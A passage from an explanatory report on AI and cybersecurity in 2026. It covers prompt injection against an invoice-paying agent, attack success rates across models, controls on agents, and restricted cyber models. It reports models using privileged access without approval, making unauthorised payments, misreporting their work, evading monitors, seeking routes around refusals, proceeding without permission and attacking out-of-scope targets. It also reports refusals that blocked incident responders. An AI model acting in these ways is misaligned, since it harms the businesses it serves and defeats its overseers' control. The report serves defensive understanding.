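The answer also depends on what counts as an AI attack. Suppose that attackers used a chatbot at some stage in 60 of 100 break-ins, perhaps to correct the grammar of an email, and that AI agents did most of the work in five of those 60. The share is 60% by the first definition and 5% by the second. If only cases where AI made a decisive difference count, and there were three of them, the share is 3%. This last figure matters most to a company deciding what to worry about, but it is also the hardest to measure, since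 nobody can rerun the attacks without AI.

Mandiant judged that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This is the closest thing to an overall estimate, but it predates Mythos and Astra. It also doesn't rule out a large role for AI. If AI lets one thief try a thousand companies instead of ten, many more companies will lose data, and investigators will still find a weak password or a missing patch in nearly every case.

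## AI agents inside a company as a security risk

The hackers who robbed Binance used one of the company's own AI tools against it. Any company that adopts AI agents takes on some of this risk, because an agent needs access to company systems to be useful. An agent that can read email and pay bills can do more harm than a chatbot that only answers questions. It can send money to the wrong person many times before anyone notices.

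Brennan Baybeck, the Oracle security chief who emphasises human oversight, says people in his field used to call humans the weakest link. Gayton reports that Baybeck now calls AI agents "the most powerful and potentially dangerous link".

### An agent that pays invoices

Whoever pays a company's suppliers handles documents from strangers and can move money. Oracle sells an agent for this work called the Payables Agent. It takes in invoices from email, supplier portals and PDF files, extracts the details, and matches them to purchase orders and delivery records. It then prepares the accounting entries, runs tax, policy and fraud checks, and sends the invoice on for approval and payment.

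A building-supplies wholesaler might have a similar agent. The agent can read the invoice mailbox, the purchase orders, the delivery records and the list of suppliers with their bank details. It has logins for the mailbox, the supplier portal and the finance system. It is allowed to pay invoices of up to $10,000 that match an order. Someone in the accounts department has to approve all other invoices.

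A fraudster now sends an invoice in the name of a regular supplier. The PDF contains a line, invisible to people, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent updates the supplier's record, the wholesaler's next payments go to the fraudster. This is *prompt injection*, which means planting text in material that an AI agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the company's instructions and the invoice's contents as one stream of text. Training can teach a model to treat the invoice only as information, but the model may still follow instructions hidden in it.

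Human clerks also fall for fake notices of changed bank details. According to the security blog Penligent, OpenAI stated in March 2026 guidance that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble such deception more than crude commands. A filter that looks only for suspicious commands would therefore miss many of these attacks.

The fraudster could do more damage if the agent had more access than it needed. The quickest way to set up the agent might be to give it the accounts payable manager's role. Oracle's *Accounts Payable Manager (Job Role)* lists many duties for such a role, including managing supplier payments, customer refunds and employee expenses, and importing bank accounts. An agent that matches invoices to orders needs very little of this access.

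An agent with too much access can cause harm even without a fraudster. If someone tells it to clear a backlog of rejected payments, it might try to fix them by changing the bank details. OpenAI looked for this sort of overreach by simulating Astra's work on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. Such behaviour was very rare overall, and Astra received about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

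The agent can also make a mistake. A supplier might email an invoice and also upload it to the portal, with the invoice number written slightly differently, and the agent might pay it twice. A person could do the same, but the agent may repeat the error with every supplier who sends invoices twice.

OpenAI tested Astra and Sol for mistakes in realistic workplace applications, using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the cases that tested for them, compared with 38.0% for Sol. OpenAI then gave both models a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. The policy, which is the default for customers, lowered the rates to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol.

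The policy removed about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of Astra's. One possible reason is that a model requests permission only for actions it identifies as needing it, and Astra's remaining errors may involve actions it fails to identify. The policy also didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3% of cases without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI again chose cases likely to provoke mistakes.

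### How often prompt injection succeeds

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a large public competition to study prompt injection. The team included staff from the security-testing company Gray Swan, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the American and British government bodies that test AI. Gray Swan uses attacks from its competitions as a standard test for new models.

OpenAI used 1,810 of these attacks on Astra. They covered coding, software tool use and computer use, and were designed to make the model steal or destroy data, damage systems or send money. The result is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan test, also after 15 attempts.

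| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies' results are only roughly comparable, because each published its own and they may have used different safeguards or sets of attacks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

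OpenAI has its own test, in which an AI model called GPT-Red invents the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in outside material. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads invoices. Astra failed on 0.21% of the hidden attacks, an 18-fold improvement over Sol.

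On Gray Swan's test, Astra's improvement over Sol was only about threefold. The tests count attempts differently, which may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's methods to train Astra, so the training probably included attacks like the ones in OpenAI's test. Gray Swan's result is likely a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

Even that result could be too optimistic if attackers build something like GPT-Red. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on scenarios from the public competition, with the older model GPT-5.1 as the target, and it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers.

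An agent's vulnerability also depends on the environment it works in. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

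If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. It took 200, which suggests that some tasks are easy to hijack and others resist almost every attempt. An attacker who fails a few times against one company might therefore do better to try another.

Models improved quickly after that. In June, VentureBeat reported that attackers succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with safeguards on. The article's headline figure was 31%, for the same model in a web browser without safeguards. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5, the next model in the series, in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive, but if one scenario in 50 had a weakness, a test of 129 would find none about 7% of the time.

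According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Even a low success rate leaves some risk when there are many attempts. If the wholesaler receives 100 planted instructions in a year, each with a 0.21% chance of fooling the agent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9979^100, or about 19%. Most real attacks will be weaker than GPT-Red's, so this estimate is probably too high for a typical small firm, though it may be too low for a bank.

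### Altman's two hours with Codex

In January 2026, Altman told an audience of developers that he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but had given in after two hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* quotes his reason: "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". He told the story again in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, saying he had meant never to let Codex take full control without checking what it was doing, but had done so "because it was so useful".

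Altman worried that other people would do the same. He thought agents were so convenient, and failed so rarely, that people would stop checking them even though a failure could be catastrophic. He feared that society would "sleepwalk" into a crisis by trusting complex models before anyone had built the security for them. He said that as models become more capable, security gaps or unwanted behaviour could go unnoticed for weeks or months.

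This is a single anecdote, but Altman runs the company that makes Codex and probably understood the risk better than most customers do. He still broke his own rule within an afternoon, so a company shouldn't expect thousands of busy employees to stick to such rules.

Two hours of good behaviour is also very weak evidence. Suppose Codex took 300 actions in that time without a mistake. A model that went wrong once in every 100 actions would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and one that did something disastrous once in every 100,000 actions would almost certainly get through all 300 without a disaster.

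Better models can make this problem worse. Someone whose agent makes a visible mistake every day will keep checking its work. If the agent makes one mistake a year, that person will probably have stopped checking by the time it happens. Companies may still be safer with the better agent if mistakes become rarer faster than people become careless, and the remaining mistakes aren't much larger.

### Identity and permissions

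The usual measures for controlling an agent are a separate identity, limited access, a spending limit, a log and human approval. Baybeck told Gayton that companies putting AI into use often lack basic controls. He sees firms that have no proper programme for governing AI, lack ordinary security, or don't understand which security duties are theirs and which are their supplier's. He gave no numbers, and Oracle sells products to fill these gaps. But a company that doesn't know which agents it has couldn't reliably report how many have too much access or how many have caused an incident.

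An agent with a separate identity has its own account instead of using an employee's. If the wholesaler's agent starts paying the wrong people, the company can see which account did it and switch that account off without locking out an employee. Smith (2026), in *Oracle AI Security Mesh Gives Each Agent Its Own Identity*, describes a new Oracle product that gives agents separate identities and grants them permissions only when needed.

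But a separate identity doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. Anyone who steals the agent's password or key can also act under its name, and the records will then show those actions as the agent's.

*Least privilege* limits the damage in both cases. Under this rule, a person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The wholesaler's agent could then read suppliers' bank details but not change them, so the planted line in the invoice would fail even if the model acted on it.

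Oracle puts some of these limits in the database itself. In *Oracle shifts agent controls toward data-layer security* (Gayton, 2026), Juan Loaiza, who heads Oracle's database business, describes a system that decides which rows, columns and individual cells an agent can see, depending on who is using it. Even if a cleverly worded prompt manipulates the model, the database won't return records the user isn't allowed to see.

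This protects the company only if the user's own access is narrow. An agent working for a finance director could still see nearly everything the director can. The limits also don't control what the agent does with the records it is allowed to see. An agent with permission to read supplier prices and send emails could email those prices to a competitor.

The invoice agent is risky because it has to read strangers' documents and also make payments. One solution is to track where information came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft method that uses information flow control to prevent prompt injection by fixed rules. The wholesaler could use the same idea so that nothing in an email can lead to a change of bank details. A drawback is that a person would have to handle the change whenever a supplier really did switch banks.

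### Fusion Claw and spending limits

Oracle's Fusion Claw combines several of these measures. Oracle introduced it on 29 September 2026, along with 25 applications that use it, for longer jobs such as reconciling accounts and planning staff schedules. *Oracle expands AI agent features with Fusion Claw* (Gillin, 2026) explains that a language model does the reasoning and planning, while conventional software does the calculations and processes the transactions. The model runs in an isolated environment and can't change business records directly.

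Customers set the agent's objectives, permissions, risk thresholds and approval requirements. They can have an employee review each plan, or let the agent carry out plans within its authority. The employee's payment limit, $100,000 in אור–אל's example, also applies to the agent.

Enforcing the payment limit in ordinary software is much safer than putting it in the model's instructions. A planted line might cause the model to attempt a $150,000 payment, but the software should block it.

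The limit works less well against smaller payments. An agent could make 20 payments of $95,000, a total of $1.9 million, without any single payment exceeding $100,000. An employee could do this too, but it would take longer, and a colleague might ask about it. Because limits designed for people partly rely on people being slow, a company that gives the same limits to an agent should also limit the total it can pay in a day.

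A spending limit also doesn't check who receives the money. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details, a $40,000 payment looks normal. The limit doesn't prevent leaks either, since emailing the customer list costs nothing.

Oracle (2026) says that Fusion Claw's supply-chain applications, announced at the October conference, work "within established permissions". How much this limits an agent depends on the permissions. If an employee still has access from three previous roles, an agent with the same permissions has it too. Gillin notes that Oracle gave no evidence of how the applications perform in real use.

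### Logs

When Fusion Claw finishes a task, it produces a record that Oracle calls an Outcome Receipt. The receipt lists the transactions, the decisions behind them and the full text of the company policies that applied. If the wholesaler's agent paid an invoice twice, a receipt like this could show whether the agent failed to run the duplicate check or ran it and misread the result.

By then the money has gone, but a log can help a company recover it and prevent the next mistake, though only if someone reads the log or a program raises an alarm. The log should also come from the software that made the payment, because a model's account of its own work can be wrong. OpenAI tests for this by giving models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as a claim that a check was done when it wasn't. Astra still made misleading statements, though about a quarter as often as Sol.

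Some companies may also want to log the model's written reasoning to see why it acted, but this has become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to try. A record of payments doesn't have this weakness, but it doesn't show why the model made them.

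### Human approval

Human approval is supposed to catch what the other measures miss, but it works only if the person checks. Altman's experience with Codex suggests that people quickly stop checking. Natalia Rachelson, who manages Oracle's Fusion applications, expects customers to start with more human review and automate more as they gain experience. "Honestly, any task can be in full auto mode," she told Gillin. Experience with an agent is a good reason to trust it with routine work, but it is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

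If someone at the wholesaler approves 200 payments a day and one payment in 20,000 is fraudulent, they will see a fraudulent one about once every 100 working days. At one minute per payment, catching it takes about 333 hours of checking, which costs roughly $13,000 at $40 an hour. If the average fraud costs less than that, the company would lose money by making them read every payment. Most people would stop reading and just click "approve" long before the hundredth day.

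If the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell a payment to a fraudster's account from a real one. The agent's summary may also repeat claims from the planted text. The reviewer needs to see the original invoice and any recent change to the bank details, and should confirm such a change by calling a number the company already had.

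A second AI model could do some of the checking, since it doesn't get bored. OpenAI's Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which another model judges certain risky commands and can block them. In OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of cases, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did. But in a separate test with other barriers, such as messages denying access, Astra looked for another way to finish the task 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. The reviewing model can also make mistakes, and a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the reviewer too.

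Human approval is more likely to work if companies ask for it less often. The wholesaler could let the agent pay routine invoices to known accounts, up to a daily limit, and require a person's approval only for first payments to new suppliers, changes of bank details and unusually large amounts. If that cut approvals from 200 a day to five, the person could spend ten minutes on each and finish within an hour.

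## OpenAI's restricted cyber models and its stake in the warning

A company can test whether its payroll server or invoice agent would withstand an attack by hiring a penetration tester, who looks for a flaw, writes an exploit, breaks in and tells the client what to repair. A criminal does the same work without telling the owner what to repair. Both may type the same request into an AI model, and the request doesn't prove that the system's owner has agreed to the attack.

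*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need models with offensive skills because attacks by AI agents are inevitable and security teams have always attacked their own systems to prepare. OpenAI accepts this argument for some customers. It limits what Astra will do for the public, gives more freedom to security workers it has vetted, and reserves GPT-6 Cyber for a small group of them.

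### What the general models refuse

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. Software outside the model screens requests about hacking and blocks those that look dangerous. The model has also learned to refuse some requests that get through.

OpenAI strengthened these protections for Astra. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as possibly high risk.

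Such barriers also stop honest people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's own tests support this. When it asked its models for help with advanced tasks such as getting around a login or combining several exploits, Sol completed 1.5% of the requests.

### Daybreak

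OpenAI gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions through Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August.

| Access | Intended work | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | General work, including basic code review and patching | Astra with all its safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, investigating break-ins, checking patches | General models with looser safeguards |
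| Daybreak Red | Writing exploits, penetration testing, simulated attacks | GPT-5.6-Cyber and, for selected customers at first, GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue removes the outside screening but leaves the model's own refusals in place. With Blue access, Sol still completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. One of OpenAI's example requests is for a program that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Of the four set-ups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester could use the program to show a client what data is exposed on an employee's laptop, but an intruder could also use it to steal that data.

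The test measured willingness more than skill. When OpenAI had models search code for flaws and write reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

Individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI verifies their identity, has them attest that their work is authorised, and monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who they are. Selected customers can use GPT-6 Cyber through Codex or their own software, but requests from their software must by default come from an approved network. These checks matter because attackers steal AI accounts. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's threat report ran a month-long campaign using other people's access keys, and a stolen Daybreak Red account would be far more useful to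 an attacker. The checks offer less protection against a dishonest employee of an approved firm, who could pass all of them.

Monitoring has also caused a dispute. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some feared they would help train a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then said that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent misuse. The difference between training and misuse prevention matters to security researchers because their sessions may contain details of unfixed flaws.

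OpenAI's main rivals have made similar arrangements. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Anthropic reorganised its own programme into three tiers in October.

### What GPT-6 Cyber can do

*OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 September that OpenAI planned to preview the model within weeks and that a few Daybreak Red customers were already testing it. OpenAI released it to selected Red customers on 5 November and said the rest of the tier would get access over the coming weeks. In September, the company had also promised $1 billion to help critical services pay for its security products.

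OpenAI demonstrated the model on two well-defended open-source projects. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Shao notes that this was more than five times as many as in a July study with Sol. The Linux exploits give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, so an outsider would first need another way in, such as a stolen password.

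It isn't clear how many of these flaws were still unpatched when OpenAI announced the results. Johnson writes that the software's owners had patched all of them, but Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, says only that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed many of its 81 flaws.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. But according to Riley, the testing company Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

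If Irregular is right, Daybreak Red gives customers permission more than extra ability. Astra's wide release is then safe only as long as its refusals and monitoring keep working, because an attacker with a reliable jailbreak would get most of what OpenAI is withholding. The models' hacking ability has grown quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while Sol solved 34.

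### Staying within the authorised scope

Before a penetration test, the client and the tester agree on which systems the tester may attack. An AI tester that attacks other systems could damage a business that never agreed to the test, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the company had therefore included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, Johnson reports.

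OpenAI then tested the model with ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives it a difficult assignment and surrounds it with easily breached supporting services as bait. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed a violation in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added the instructions, it observed no violations from GPT-6 Cyber.

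This is a large improvement, but a result of zero doesn't rule out a low rate of violations. If OpenAI had seen none in 1,500 runs with the instructions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. The model had also practised on a similar situation, so the test is weak evidence of how it would respond to other kinds of temptation.

Astra's test record is a reason for this caution. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, by OpenAI's account, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But in outside evaluations, Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and carried on without getting it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card, the model's published safety report, saying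 that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

### The US government's review

US officials examined Astra before its release, but they had no power to approve or reject it. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains that an executive order from June lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorise licensing or advance approval.

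Brockman said the government had not raised anything that OpenAI needed to change. This offers limited reassurance because no one outside the process knows what the officials tested. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman called the process "a very good partnership" but declined to describe it. The European Commission can also evaluate models, but only once they are on the market. So the decision to restrict Astra's strongest cyber abilities rested on OpenAI's own rating of the model as Critical.

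### What refusals cost Hugging Face

When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the intruders' commands and exploits. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, Hugging Face said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". OpenAI's models had carried out the break-in, but the blocked requests had gone to Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini.

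Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider can block a request. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, including the stolen passwords in it, within the company.

By 21 July, the break-in was over and OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

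Vetted access helps most if a company has it before an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves, so that it is ready in an emergency. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. If a provider let anyone who claimed to be a victim analyse live attack code, attackers could get access by making the same claim.

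### How long restriction can help

The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks such restrictions are futile. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he argues that any technical lead US companies have is now only a few months. He cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that he says rivals the leading American ones. He also says the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's flaw-finding results with a cheaper model. In his view, limits on American models mostly push defenders towards Chinese ones.

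Hugging Face's experience supports the last point, but GLM 5.2's ability to make sense of 17,000 recorded events doesn't show that it could have carried out the break-in. The evidence that cheaper models can find flaws is also stronger than the evidence that they can build difficult exploits. Restrictions on the strongest models may therefore still deny attackers capabilities they can't easily get elsewhere.

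A lead of a few months can also be useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws at once, and companies fix 150 of them a month. If attackers get an equally good model after three months, 550 flaws will remain. If they get it after six months, only 100 will remain. Doubling the repair rate to 300 a month would help as much as doubling the lead.

The real benefit is probably smaller, because attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch may need only a weaker model to exploit it on unpatched machines.

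Defenders would also need a new lead with every generation of models. Schneier points out that newer models will attack software that older ones wrote, so he thinks defenders need the most capable models available. This supports giving more defenders access quickly, which Daybreak could do if OpenAI approved applicants fast enough, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have the same access on the same day.

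### What OpenAI gains from the warning

OpenAI builds models that make attacks easier, and it sells tools for defending against those attacks to the companies Altman was warning. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. Shao reports that OpenAI sees this market as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. In August, OpenAI hired Dali Rajic, who has a background in security software, as chief revenue officer. When Altman spoke in Las Vegas, Oracle was announcing AI Security Mesh, a product of its partnership with OpenAI.

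At Stanford, Altman proposed a "new kind of defense shield" that uses the same technology as the attacks. Dellinger called this the "arms dealer model of selling to both sides of a conflict". The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI tries to keep attackers off its models. But attackers do use commercial AI, and fear of them helps sell Daybreak.

Dellinger also suggests that Altman may have understated the danger earlier, because fully admitting it could have strengthened the push to slow AI development while he was working towards a stock market listing. If so, OpenAI benefits when companies worry enough to buy protection, but not when governments worry enough to stop it from building stronger models. Altman's October message suited both interests, because he told companies that the problem was urgent and that the answer was more AI.

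AppleInsider called the industry's August appeal for help "tone-deaf", objecting mainly to who was asking. Others objected to how OpenAI presented the Hugging Face break-in. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said that OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Schneier likewise wrote that the company had turned a major security failure into a PR opportunity, though he considers the danger itself real. OpenAI's first statement gave them some grounds for this, because it described the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to them.

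Altman himself made the same kind of accusation against Anthropic after it announced Mythos, saying the company was using fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. By October he was complaining that organisational leaders had "somewhat moved on" from the alarm Mythos had caused. He may have changed his mind as the evidence grew, but a manager who ignored Mythos in the spring could have cited that accusation as a reason.

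### The replies to the critics

One reply is Magouyrk's point that the flaws were already there. A better one is that rivals would build such models anyway, and Kimi K3 is some evidence for this. If hacking skill comes with programming skill, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests, OpenAI could keep its models from gaining hacking skill only by giving up on better programming models, which its competitors would probably keep developing.

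OpenAI wrote in August that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare" and that it wanted to equip them before attackers could use offensive AI at scale. By this argument, if attackers will have a model as strong as GPT-6 Cyber by next summer whatever OpenAI does, companies are better off with defenders who can use one now.

This argument holds only if OpenAI's work does not make next summer's attackers arrive sooner. That is doubtful, because AI companies watch one another closely and a strong release by one puts pressure on the rest to match it. The argument also depends on a restricted model doing no harm while it is restricted. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, so limiting who could use it did not protect Hugging Face. Dellinger adds that OpenAI had urged the whole industry to monitor models' written reasoning but had not done so in its own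 training runs.

OpenAI can strengthen its argument by securing its own experiments, as it has promised, and by getting its models to defenders who can't pay for them. The $1 billion subsidy is a step toward the second goal, though it may also win OpenAI customers who stay after the subsidy ends.

### Motive and truth

OpenAI's commercial motive makes its warning weaker evidence of serious danger, because the company might have issued it even if the danger were exaggerated. The warning could still be true. Suppose a manager thinks the danger is equally likely to be serious or exaggerated. If Altman would certainly warn companies about a serious danger, and would have an 80% chance of giving the same warning about an exaggerated one, hearing him should raise the manager's estimate that the danger is serious from 50% to only about 56%.

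Better evidence that AI has become good at finding serious flaws comes from people and institutions with less to gain. Daniel Stenberg sells no AI model and would presumably have preferred fewer reports about curl. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, and the governments that told website owners to patch PHP were not selling them anything. Few commentators are entirely free of interests, however. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which complained that few people seemed ready to face what the Hugging Face incident implied, discloses at the start that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

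OpenAI's stake in the warning matters most where outsiders can't check its claims. Nobody outside the company can confirm the number of flaws that shocked Altman, and the 0.07% violation rate comes from OpenAI's own test. But Mozilla can confirm whether the 81 Firefox flaws were real, and it has already fixed many of them.

OpenAI's commercial interest is also a stronger reason to doubt Altman's remedy than his diagnosis. His claim that patching won't be enough is slightly awkward for a company that sells help with patching, which makes it a little more believable. His claim that the solution is a shield made of AI is what a seller of AI would be expected to say. A company can accept that the danger is real and still get a second opinion on what to buy, especially since many of the 2026 break-ins began with exposed passwords and unpatched devices, which it can deal with using tools it already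 has.

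## What companies can do when they cannot fix every flaw

Altman told companies that they may need new approaches to security, but he didn't describe any. The "defense shield" he had proposed at Stanford was not much more specific. Companies can use AI to find and repair flaws faster. They can also arrange their systems so that an intruder who exploits one flaw can't do much damage. Software makers can prevent some kinds of flaw by writing in safer programming languages or by proving mathematically that a program does what it should.

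### Finding and fixing flaws faster

Oracle AI Security Mesh, which Oracle (2026) announced on the day of Altman's talk as "powered by OpenAI", is close to what he seems to have had in mind. Oracle runs the service for its customers. It covers systems in Oracle's cloud, in other companies' clouds and on customers' own machines. Suppose a furniture retailer wants to check its online shop. From Smith's account, the work would go like this:

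1. The retailer decides which systems the service may test, perhaps the shop but not the warehouse, and supplies information about them.
2. OpenAI's cyber models study how the shop behaves and investigate how someone could exploit a weakness.
3. The service helps the retailer's security team rank the most serious risks. It also supplies evidence, including test results and the steps that reproduce each flaw.
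4. When there is a proposed fix, the service tests it and checks that the shop still works as expected.
5. The retailer approves or rejects the change.
6. The service applies the approved change.

The fourth step could save the most time, because a fast, reliable test would remove much of the reason for delaying patches.

It is hard to judge how well the service works. EconoTimes' *Oracle Requires Approval Before AI Security Mesh Applies Fixes* (2026) reports that Oracle gave no price or general availability date at launch, and that neither company identified the models or published benchmark results. A buyer would want to know how many real flaws the service finds, how many of its reports are false alarms and how often its fixes break something.

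The retailer's own staff may also limit how quickly it can fix flaws. If the service proposes 40 fixes a week and an engineer needs half an hour to understand each one, approving them takes 20 hours a week.

The service will probably help most with software that the customer wrote. If the retailer bought its shop software from a supplier, it usually can't rewrite the faulty line, so it has to wait for the supplier's patch or work around the flaw.

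A temporary block can help while a company waits to install a patch. *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation* (Geller, 2026) describes a November product that protects systems while organisations test patches. Such a block generally stops the harmful action without repairing the flaw. For example, if overlong web addresses crash a program, a filter in front of it can reject them. An attacker may find another route to the same flaw, so the company still needs the patch.

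### Deciding which flaws can wait

Oracle's July 2026 update contained 1,449 new security patches across its products. An IT manager quoted in TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the “Patch Apocalypse”* says Microsoft now releases about a thousand a month. Few companies use all of the affected products, but even a fraction of these patches is a lot for a small team.

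In June, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and leave the rest for later. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the text of the order, bases the deadline on four questions:

- Can anyone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Do attackers already use the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

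Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. They must also check whether someone broke in before they patched it, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw in the CVE catalogue. A company can use the same answers as a government department, and only has to work out which of its own systems are reachable from the internet.

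CISA found that only 1% of federal agencies' vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days, and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update, AFCEA reports. If a company has 400 flaws in a month and each takes half an hour to fix and test, treating them all as urgent would take 200 hours. If CISA's percentages applied, four would be urgent, and more than 240 could wait for an update the company was going to install anyway. The percentages will differ for a company with more old software or more systems on the internet.

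This method depends on knowing which flaws attackers use, and they may start using one that seemed safe to leave. Some defenders therefore want to stop ranking flaws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Two sandbox escapes, one coalition and 622 patches* quotes a panellist who says defenders have begun to use AI to fix everything, an idea that "was silly a year ago". Fixing everything is now realistic for a company that controls its own code and can test changes automatically, but much less so for a factory that must stop a machine for every update.

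### Limiting what an intruder can reach

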